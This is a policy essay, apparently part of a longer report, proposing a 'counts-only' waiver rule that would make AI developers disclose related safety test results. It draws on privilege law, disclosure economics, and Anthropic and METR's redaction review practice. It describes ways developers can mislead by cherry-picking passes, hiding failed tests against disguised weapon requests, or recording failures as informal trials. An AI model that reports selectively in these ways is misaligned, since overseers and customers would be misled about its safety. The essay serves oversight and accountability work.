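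This rule requires far less disclosure than subject-matter waiver does. In 2011 the same court let the government withhold detainees' accounts of their treatment in CIA custody, although officials had released a good deal about the agency's interrogation methods, because those general descriptions did not match what particular prisoners had said. Under this rule, the invented developer would not have to disclose anything about the second test.

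Judges have occasionally read the rule more generously. In *New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014), newspaper reporters and the American Civil Liberties Union sought a legal memorandum on using a drone to kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen. Senior officials had assured the public that such killings were lawful, and the department had released a paper with much of the same reasoning. Partly because of these public statements, the Second Circuit ordered the department to release the legal analysis but allowed it to redact intelligence information.

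This comparison gives developers only limited support. Judges defer to the government on classified information partly because the Constitution gives the president responsibility for national security. An AI company has no such responsibility, and it profits from favorable information about itself. The comparison does show that when secrecy protects the public, courts tend to order disclosure only of material that is already public or harmless. A rule for AI developers could similarly let them withhold dangerous prompts while requiring them to disclose the failure rate.

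### Sincere secrets and pretexts

Waiver could apply even if the developer's engineers honestly believed that the second test's results were sensitive. A court deciding whether a litigant has waived privilege looks at what the litigant did with the material, and does not have to find that the litigant lied about wanting confidentiality. Sanmina wanted to keep its lawyers' memoranda private, but it lost protection for parts of them because it had relied on a report that used them.

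A different complaint is that the company's stated reason for secrecy is a pretext, meaning that it is not the real reason. For example, a company might cite public safety when it mainly fears bad publicity. Proving pretext usually requires evidence of what people were thinking, and a company with mixed motives can always point to the respectable one. If the information does not qualify for protection, the company has nothing to waive.

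Oregon's experience shows how hard it is to judge whether large numbers of trade secret claims are sincere. By May 2020 drug manufacturers had made 4,865 claims in 1,112 reports, and according to PhRMA the total had passed 10,500 by December 2023. The Ninth Circuit noted that the state had never disclosed any of the information. Some of the claims were surely exaggerated, but we cannot determine how many from these totals alone.

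For trade secrets, a waiver-style rule would avoid much of this difficulty. A regulator would ask whether the hypothetical developer had relied on the first test and whether readers needed the second test to judge the first. It would not need to ask whether the developer sincerely regarded its 40 failures as commercially sensitive. Sincerity might affect the size of a fine, but not whether the developer had to disclose the second test.

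The same approach would be dangerous for hazardous information, because it would defeat honest claims along with dishonest ones. If the disguised prompts could really help someone make a weapon, they should stay secret even if the developer has behaved badly and is using the danger as an excuse. An expert should therefore check whether the danger is real and how much of the file it covers, rather than investigate the developer's motive. Releasing the prompts and the answers may well be dangerous, but releasing the number 40 is unlikely to be.

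## Would a waiver rule lead developers to publish more or less?

A rule that required developers to disclose all related records whenever they published a good result would probably lead some to publish less, including some whose models are safe. A rule that required them to disclose only the number of tests and their outcomes would deter fewer developers from publishing. Either rule could also lead developers to run fewer tests or keep fewer records, which may be harder to prevent.

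The main objection to a waiver rule is that a developer can escape it by publishing nothing. If publishing a good result in a system card could force a company to disclose the rest of the file, its lawyers would presumably advise it to leave the result out. Readers would lose the favourable evidence and still not see the unfavourable evidence. How often developers would choose silence depends on what readers conclude from it, and two economists gave an optimistic answer in 1981.

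### Why silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would make more money by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, if he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

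Since buyers always assume the worst that is consistent with the seller's statement, the seller gains nothing by hiding the truth. On these assumptions, even a monopolist cannot mislead rational buyers, and a law that requires disclosure adds little to a law against lying.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them, but may not falsify them. Buyers assume that whatever he conceals is unfavourable, so he reveals everything. Milgrom pointed out that this works only if buyers can verify that he has reported everything he knows. He suggested, but did not carry out, a study of a salesman whose total amount of data nobody could check. Readers of a system card are in the position of that salesman's buyers, because they cannot check how much data the developer has.

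In a second version, buyers have time for only a few of the salesman's results. He shows them the best ones, and they assume the rest are no better than the worst one he showed. These buyers aren't fooled, but they learn less than they would from the full set.

### Why developers can often stay silent anyway

Publishing can cost a company money, for example because competitors learn from it. According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a company facing a fixed cost of disclosure publishes only results above a threshold, and that the threshold rises with the cost. Readers then can't assume the worst about a silent company, because its results may be decent but not good enough to justify the cost. Verrecchia later found that the threshold falls when the information is more precise, because withholding it does the company more damage.

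Disclosure can hurt AI developers even if they publish no technical details. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn the people who defend against it. A rival can infer from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, and may speed up its own research. In the model, laboratories with the most valuable lead keep quiet more often because they have the most to lose.

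In Ding's model, rewarding laboratories for warnings produces more warnings, but over a wide range it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk if the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too.

Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans, so the example illustrates the incentive but does not prove that a rival responded to it. It is still a reason to exempt warnings from a waiver rule, because developers would have even more to lose by publishing bad news if a warning waived confidentiality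 for their other records.

Silence is also safer when readers don't know whether the company has anything to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. If investors are unsure whether a manager has the information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information. Outsiders know that the large AI developers test their models, but they often don't know whether a developer has run a particular test, such as one with disguised requests for help with weapons.

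Readers may also fail to draw the conclusion that Grossman and Milgrom expected. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some players had private information that they could reveal to others. They usually revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The informed players predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

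A laboratory game is much simpler than the market for AI models, and a large corporate buyer may be more suspicious than a volunteer in an experiment. But few chatbot customers get the repeated feedback that might teach them to distrust a developer's silence, because they never learn what the developer left out.

### Five passes, or five out of ten

A calculation shows how much an omission can mislead readers. Suppose an AI model is either safe or unsafe, and they initially consider the two equally likely. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. For either kind of model, the result of one test does not affect the chance of passing another.

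Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so a single failure cancels almost three passes.

The developer publishes five passes. If it ran only those five tests, the odds that the model is safe are 1.8⁵ to 1, or about 19 to 1, so readers should be about 95% confident that it is safe. If it ran ten tests and the other five failed, the odds are 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ to 1, or about 0.006 to 1, so readers should be only about 0.6% confident.

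*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) uses the term "naive belief" for what readers would conclude if they ignored the possibility of hidden results. Here the naive belief is 95%. More sceptical readers would want to know how many tests the developer ran, but they can't see that number in the paper's model or in most system cards.

Publishing a few failures doesn't prove that a report is complete. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that a sender who can omit data does best, roughly, by claiming a better result than the true one and publishing a large set of data that looks typical of the claimed result. In the example, an unsafe model that took 100 tests would pass about 50. Its developer could publish those 50 passes and only six of the failures. The published pass rate would then be 89%, about what readers would expect from a safe model.

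Limiting a developer's choice of what to publish can make the same amount of evidence more useful. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, showed that when someone can reveal only part of what they know, rules limiting their choice of what to reveal can sometimes make the disclosure more informative.

Suppose the system card has room for five results and readers know that the developer ran ten tests. If the developer chooses which five to publish, nearly every safe model can supply five passes, but so can 62% of unsafe ones. A reader who understands this should raise their confidence that the model is safe only from 50% to about 62%. If a rule had fixed the five tests in advance, only 3% of unsafe models would pass them all, and an identical card would justify 95% confidence.

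### Three rules compared

Now suppose the developer has run ten tests and wants readers to think its model is safe. Its payoff is their confidence in the model's safety, in percentage points, minus its loss from any secrets it has to expose. If it publishes nothing, their confidence stays at 50. For now, assume readers take published results at face value and draw no conclusion from silence.

Full subject-matter waiver would require the developer to disclose the prompts, methods and other records behind all ten tests. A counts-only rule would require it to publish only the number of passes and failures.

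| Rule | Five passes out of ten | Ten passes out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Publishes the five passes; confidence rises to 95% | Publishes; confidence rises to 99.7% |
| Full subject-matter waiver | Stays silent; confidence stays at 50% | Publishes only if its secrets are worth less than about 50 points |
| Counts only | Stays silent; confidence stays at 50% | Publishes; confidence rises to 99.7% |

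Full waiver and the counts-only rule work equally well against the developer that failed five tests. Under either rule, it can no longer raise readers' confidence to 95%, so it publishes nothing. Readers still think the model has an even chance of being safe, which is far too generous, but closer to the truth than 95%.

Full waiver can keep a developer with good results from publishing. If its secrets are worth 60 points, publishing ten passes leaves it with 99.7 − 60, or 39.7 points, so it prefers to stay silent and keep 50. A developer with eight passes out of ten could raise readers' confidence to about 82%, so secrets worth 32 points would be enough to keep it from publishing. Under the counts-only rule, both developers would publish.

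In this example, the objection holds against full waiver but mostly fails against the counts-only rule. The additional developers who stay silent under full waiver all have good results and valuable secrets.

The example favors counts in two ways. It assumes that all the tests are equally hard, but a real developer could run ten easy ones and truthfully report ten passes. Readers would need to know something about the prompts to notice, which is partly why the judge in *Concord v. Anthropic* eventually ordered the publishers to produce some prompts as well as counts. The example also leaves out the harm that disclosing counts may do to the developer, since rivals could infer from a high failure rate that the chatbot knows enough to be dangerous. That harm is probably much smaller than the harm from disclosing its prompts and methods.

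### When readers distrust silence

Suppose instead that readers know the developer has run ten tests and think carefully about why it might not publish the counts. At first they expect developers with eight or more passes to publish and the rest to keep quiet, so they give a silent developer's model a 7% chance of being safe. But a developer with seven passes could raise that estimate to 33% by publishing, so it publishes too.

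Readers now assume that a silent developer had six passes or fewer, which lowers their confidence to about 1.5%. A developer with six passes can raise that to 5% by publishing. The process continues until nobody gains from silence, as in Grossman's apple example. Even the developer with five passes publishes, and readers correctly arrive at 0.6%.

Distrust also makes full waiver work better, but less reliably. Suppose everybody knows that a developer's secrets are worth 60 points. If readers expect developers with eight or more passes to publish, their confidence in a silent one is only 7%. A developer with eight passes then gets about 22 points by publishing, after subtracting the value of its secrets, and 7 by staying silent, so it publishes as readers expected.

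But if readers expect every developer to stay silent because the secrets are so valuable, they learn nothing from silence and their confidence stays at 50%. Even a developer with ten passes then prefers silence, so the readers' expectation is again correct. Full waiver could therefore lead to either a lot of disclosure or none, with the same tests and secrets.

Under the counts-only rule, readers distrust silence less if, as in Dye's model, they don't know whether the developer has anything to disclose. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the developer ran no tests, and that otherwise it ran ten. Developers with seven or fewer passes then do best by staying silent, because readers can't tell them from developers that didn't test. Readers put the chance that a silent developer's model is safe at about 35%, which is far more credit than a developer with five passes deserves. They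 would need to know that it had run the tests before they could hold its silence against it.

### Fewer tests

A developer can also avoid bad results by not looking for them. In the example with trusting readers, a developer that can stay silent about a bad count expects a payoff of about 72 points before it runs its ten tests. If it has to publish whatever it finds, it expects exactly 50, because good and bad results balance out. It would also get 50 by not testing, so even a small testing cost would be enough to deter it.

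*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) centers on this trade-off. Given what firms already know about their products' risks, consumers are better off if firms must disclose it. But firms learn more about risks when they are free to withhold bad news, so consumers might be better off under voluntary disclosure.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) present a paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*. A seller will avoid testing, and so have nothing to disclose, only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes to dispel the suspicion. Buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller who reports nothing under a mandatory rule has not tested, which looks less bad than hiding a result.

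*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that may be fined if it is caught concealing what it has learned. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from looking for information.

Some of the lost tests might not be worth much. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to acquire information and that mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers. Testing a finished product only to promote it can waste money. But Shavell distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of what is being sold. A test that finds a hole in a weapons safeguard provides the second kind of information if the developer can then repair the hole.

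AI developers have reasons to test that these simple models leave out. They want to fix faults before customers find them, and their own safety frameworks commit them to assessing dangerous capabilities. Polinsky and Shavell begin with firms that are not liable for the harm their products cause, but an AI developer facing lawsuits would have more reason to learn about its product's risks. A waiver rule would therefore probably not end routine testing. It would be more likely to discourage the difficult, optional tests that a developer runs mainly to have something to publish.

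A counts-only rule might also encourage developers to stop testing early. After five passes out of five, readers are 95% confident that the model is safe. Another five tests would, on average, leave their confidence unchanged, so a developer that cared only about readers' opinions would not pay for them. The published count would be accurate, but the extra tests might have exposed the roughly one in 20 models with this record that are unsafe.

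Some theoretical work supports keeping the number of tests hidden. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that the audience is never worse off when it can't observe how a sender gathers evidence. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a related 2009 result by Henry, in which a sender may do more research when that research is hidden, to overcome suspicion of selective reporting.

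These results are a good reason not to assume that more openness always helps. But they depend on readers responding sensibly to what they can't see, and the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many people don't. If readers are trusting, a developer can use the hidden tests to collect five passes and hide the failures.

### Fewer records

A count of test results is reliable only if the records behind it are complete. A developer could still class its failed tests as informal trials and not record them, so five passes out of ten would be reported as five out of five.

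Full waiver would give engineers a broader reason to write less down, because it could expose their analysis as well as their results. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar worry about lawyers when it protected their work product. An engineer who suspects that a safeguard fails against a certain kind of disguise might tell a colleague instead of putting it in a report. The company could then find it harder to fix the safeguard, and an outside reviewer might never hear of the suspicion.

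Developers need some records, such as the logs from automated tests, which engineers use to compare one version of a model with the next. Candid analysis and informal attempts are easier to leave unrecorded, so a waiver rule would probably affect those first. Under a counts-only rule, engineers would have less reason to censor their analysis, since nobody outside the company would read it, but the company would still be tempted to leave failures out of the count.

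### When the law requires publication

Where state law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, as California's already does, they cannot lawfully stay completely silent. This greatly weakens the main objection to a waiver rule, that it would discourage developers from publishing.

In the example, a developer that had to publish its counts could not hide five failures by staying silent. Even trusting readers would give its model only a 0.6% chance of being safe, while a model with ten passes would get 99.7%. But if the duty to publish came with full waiver, a developer with secrets worth 60 points could no longer protect them by staying silent. It would end up with 39.7 points despite a perfect record, and might decide not to test.

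Developers could publish less than they do now and still meet the duty to publish, because the required summaries can be short, while their system cards and risk reports often run to many pages. Under full waiver, each additional detail might expose more of the file, so a cautious company would cut its report to the legal minimum. Readers could lose voluntary admissions, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors, unless the rule exempted unfavourable evidence. A counts-only rule would give the company less reason to cut, because adding a paragraph about one test would expose only the number of related tests and their results.

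Most smaller developers can still stay silent, and all developers can stay silent about lesser risks. Even a large developer has no failures to report if its safety framework doesn't call for a test with disguised requests and it never runs one.

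## What would a workable rule for AI safety evidence look like?

A workable rule would apply when a developer uses a favourable test result to persuade someone that its model is safe. The developer would then have to publish the results of its related tests and let an independent reviewer read the records behind them. A regulator could order the developer to correct or withdraw the claim. No country or state appears to have such a rule. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest, but Anthropic largely decides when it applies.

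Anyone drafting the rule would have to decide what triggers it, which tests count as related, what the developer must disclose, who may see the disclosed material, and who settles disputes and with what sanction. A hypothetical case helps show the trade-offs in each decision.

Suppose a developer advertises that its model "refuses 98% of dangerous biology requests". The figure comes from a test in which the model refused 490 of 500 direct requests. In a second test, the model refused only 292 of 400 requests that staff had disguised, or 73%. The developer does not mention the second test. When a journalist asks about other results, the developer cites trade secrets and public safety.

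### What triggers the rule

The simplest trigger would be any publication, since nobody would have to argue about why the developer had published. But it would also discourage developers from warning other laboratories or admitting that a safeguard had failed.

Alternatively, the rule could require reliance, as most courts do before they extend a waiver. It could apply when a developer uses a favourable result in an advertisement, a sales document or a filing meant to persuade officials. Warnings and unfavourable results would never trigger it. A summary that state law compels would trigger it only if the developer quoted the summary to persuade someone.

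Reliance is harder to define. If only test results triggered the rule, a developer could avoid further disclosure by replacing "98%" with "industry-leading safeguards." The rule should therefore cover any safety claim that a reasonable customer would assume was based on testing. That wording would cause some disputes over borderline claims, but it would clearly cover the biology advertisement.

### Which tests are related

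The developer would prefer to define the subject as "the test we advertised", which would exclude the second test. A critic might prefer "biological risk", which could include years of the company's most hazardous research. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Judge van Keulen based the scope of the waiver on what the publishers wanted to prove. A regulator could similarly start from the words of the claim, as an ordinary customer would read them.

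Suppose the developer's file contains three more tests. One used the same disguises against an older safeguard, which the developer replaced before releasing the model. Another measured how often the model refused to help with cyberattacks. The third measured how much biology information the model could provide with its safeguards off. The advertisement concerns how the model on sale responds to biology requests, so the 292 refusals are related to it and these three tests are not. If the developer had claimed that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, the third test would be related too.

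The developer could reduce its duty by advertising only that the model refuses 98% of *direct* requests. This is partly good, because the narrower claim is less misleading. But many customers would not know that disguised requests are a problem, so the rule could still require the developer to note that it had tested those as well.

A developer might also try to reclassify a test that went badly as an informal trial. To make that harder, the rule could require developers to register each test, with its purpose and planned size, before running it. Leading medical journals have required something similar for clinical trials since 2005. Engineers could still run unregistered experiments, but the developer could not cite them in public. The reviewer would need access to the logs to check whether staff had rehearsed a test informally until they found a version the model would pass.

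No definition of a related test will work for every claim. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that outsiders can verify or falsify. If a developer says that the risk of catastrophe is "very low", nobody can list all the tests that are relevant to it. The rule would be much more useful for claims like the 98% figure.

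### What the developer must open

Publishing counts would discourage favourable disclosures less than opening the full records would, but the counts have to be separate for each test. In the biology case, the model refused 782 of 900 requests across the two tests, or 87%. The developer could raise that rate to 96% without fixing anything by running 4,100 more direct requests, if the model again refused 98% of them.

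Each count also needs a short description, such as "direct requests" or "disguised requests", and the version of the model tested. Readers would learn more about how hard the requests were from a longer summary, but the developer would write it and could emphasize whatever is flattering. The prompts and answers would settle most questions about difficulty. They are also the most dangerous part of the file and the most useful to competitors, so only people who have to check the counts should read them.

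### Anthropic's rule for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already provides for outsiders to read material withheld from the public. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic may redact a public risk report for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it.

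Anthropic has to obtain an outside review of a report only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. "Significantly redacted" means that the report leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, so that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with it.

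The first condition would work well in a statute because it depends on what the reader can judge rather than on how many lines the company has blacked out. At Anthropic, though, the official in charge of the policy, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes the decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could object if they thought the public version left out too much.

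The second condition greatly narrows the duty. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it concludes that the model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped double the pace of progress. In its August report, the company expressed less certainty privately than publicly on a closely related question, whether AI had sped up progress by a factor of two. Anthropic's own judgment on a disputed question therefore helps determine whether an outsider must check its conclusions.

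Under these conditions, the biology developer could redact its second test without outside review if its model was not close to automating AI research. Anthropic's August report apparently did not require a review, but METR reviewed two sections of it anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review of any report. A legislature that borrowed Anthropic's rule should keep the first condition and drop the second.

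### How METR judges a redaction

Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to assess redactions by four criteria, which METR had already applied in its October 2025 review:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the company's stated reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions are a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
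- **Materiality:** whether the missing material matters to any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report.

If the biology developer had blacked out its whole second test, a reviewer would probably accept public safety as a reason for hiding the disguises and the model's answers, but not for hiding the number 292. The developer's wish to avoid losing sales when customers learn the true refusal rate is not a legitimate interest to weigh. The number is plainly material because it contradicts the advertisement.

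The fourth criterion is too narrow, because a reviewer can also *agree* with a company based on evidence that readers can't see. METR went further in 2025 by identifying the redacted material that supported its agreement with Anthropic. A rule should require reviewers to report both kinds of reliance.

METR summarizes redactions at the top of its reports. Under the approach to transparency it published on October 14, 2026, METR had the right to disclose in its November publications whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR used that right in its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information.

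Lawyers have the same difficulty with a privilege log, the list of documents that a party to a federal lawsuit is withholding as privileged. The party must describe each document well enough for its opponent to assess the claim of privilege, without revealing the privileged information. An opponent who finds the description too vague can ask the judge to read the document.

### The judge's private reading

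METR's work resembles this private reading, or *in camera* review, because the owner keeps its secret while someone else checks whether the secrecy is justified.

The main difference between a judge and METR is power. Neither side in a lawsuit hires the judge. A judge who thinks a passage should be disclosed can order its owner to produce it, and the losing side can usually seek review from a higher court. METR can announce that a redaction is unjustified, but the company can leave it in place.

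In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the tax authorities wanted a judge to examine privileged material for evidence that a client had used its lawyers to further a crime or fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court required them first to show enough facts for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the examination might reveal such evidence. A similar threshold could determine when a regulator opens a developer's full records. An employee's complaint, a reviewer's objection, or a registered test with no published result would meet it.

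METR has its own advantages over a judge, because it understands AI testing and can read a report early enough to improve it. An earlier version of its 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant problems with Anthropic's argument. After Anthropic revised its report, the published review listed nine minor and three significant problems, some of them new.

A dispute in Britain shows why a private reading can be useful even after a reviewer has reported. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November study. White (2026), head of Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, giving the same commercial reason the company had given METR. White called the difficulty of verifying METR's work a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

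In a reply sent the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private. Byrne is right that White's reason is mainly an argument against publication. It would justify refusing a private reading only if Anthropic expected the committee to leak. That risk is real, and the politicians on the committee would also need technical help to interpret the evidence. Letting the members and a technical adviser read the study at Anthropic's office, without taking copies, would reduce both problems.

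### Who chooses the reviewer

Developers currently decide which outsiders get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. However, White's letter describes Anthropic's continuing work with the British government's AI Security Institute.

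The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected to the comparison, arguing that METR was too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it had no authority the company could not revoke.

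METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has told the press it employs only about 35 people. METR also refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a great deal. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there, but Anthropic applies that standard itself, subject to the Trust's approval.

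The reviewer's lack of legal authority is the most important of these objections for designing a rule, though Gyges treats it as the least important. More staff and stricter conflict checks would not help if the company could send the reviewer away.

In October, Anthropic answered part of the criticism with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The evaluators were meant to close the gap between what Anthropic and outsiders understood about the company's systems.

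*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the contract terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged communications with lawyers and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

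These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on October 20, still under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it, although the company redacted nothing. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and expected different terms in future. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's two November publications. The narrower categories may therefore not yet have had a real test.

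Anthropic can fairly reply that it already gives outsiders more access than American law requires. No state yet requires a developer to let in an outside reviewer, and White's letter describes the company's recent safety steps as voluntary. This is a good defence against a charge of unusual secrecy but a weak argument against a rule, because a developer can withdraw voluntary access, and a rule must also cover developers that have never offered any.

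A regulator could assign reviewers and charge developers for them, so that developers had no say in the choice. But few people are qualified to do this work, and a regulator might assign someone who had never tested an AI model. A reasonable compromise would let the developer pick a reviewer from a list the regulator had approved, but not dismiss that reviewer before the report came out.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment inside AI companies, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate problems. Quarterly reports would be too slow for an advertisement that customers are already reading, so the rule would need a shorter deadline for checking specific claims. The reviewer would also need the right to take unresolved objections to the regulator, regardless of its confidentiality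 agreement with the developer.

### Correct the claim or withdraw it

When a reviewer objects, someone other than the developer should decide who is right, because the developer has an interest in the outcome. A court could decide fairly, but the advertisement might run for years before it ruled. A regulator that can demand records, such as a state attorney general, could act faster, and the developer could appeal to a court if it disagreed.

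The best sanction to borrow from waiver law is the choice in *Bittaker* between producing the material and dropping the claim. The regulator could give the biology developer 14 days to publish the missing counts or withdraw the 98% figure.

Withdrawal works less well outside court because a judge can disregard withdrawn evidence, while customers who have seen "98%" may remember it for months. A developer that withdraws its figure should also have to tell those customers that it was incomplete.

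Developers that ignored an order or published false counts would face fines. These should rise with the company's revenue, rather than have a fixed maximum as California's do. The regulator should never publish hazardous records as a punishment.

### What each reader would receive

In the biology case, the developer would have to add one sentence to its advertisement: "In a second test, the model refused 292 of 400 disguised requests." Customers would learn that the safeguard was weaker than the headline figure suggested, but the disclosure would give an attacker little practical help.

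| Material | Public | Reviewer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests and refusals in each test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of disguise, and the refusal rate for each | Only after the developer has fixed the weakness | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts and the model's answers | No | Yes, on the developer's premises | Only in a dispute, on the developer's premises |
| Register and logs of tests | No | Yes | On request |
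| Lawyers' advice about the advertisement | No | No | No |

The reviewer would check the register for other related tests and then read the 108 answers in which the model did not refuse. Reading them could help the developer. If the developer argues that 60 of the answers were too vague or inaccurate to be dangerous, and the reviewer's biologists agree about 40 of them, the developer could add that the model gave dangerous help in 68 cases, or 17%, rather than leave customers to assume 27%. The biologists should judge the ten unrefused answers in the first test by the same standard.

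The regulator would receive the reviewer's findings and the refusal rate for each disguise, but no copy of the prompts or answers. If the developer disputed the figure of 68, the regulator could send its own expert to read the answers at the company's office. Keeping the transcripts in one place would lower the risk of a leak but would make the work slower and more expensive.

Neither the reviewer nor the regulator needs the lawyers' advice to check a refusal rate. Leaving the advice out also avoids the selective-waiver problem, since the developer would not be showing anyone privileged material.

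Publishing even a count might sometimes be dangerous for a while, for example if it drew attackers to a weakness that the developer could repair within weeks. The regulator could then let the developer delay publication for up to 90 days if the developer stopped advertising the 98% in the meantime. Suppose the developer repairs the safeguard and repeats the second test, and the model now refuses 388 of 400 disguised requests. The developer could advertise again with the new result beside the old 98%, as long as it had also repeated the first test on the repaired safeguard. It would still have to disclose the earlier count of 292 to customers who had relied on the first advertisement when they bought the model.
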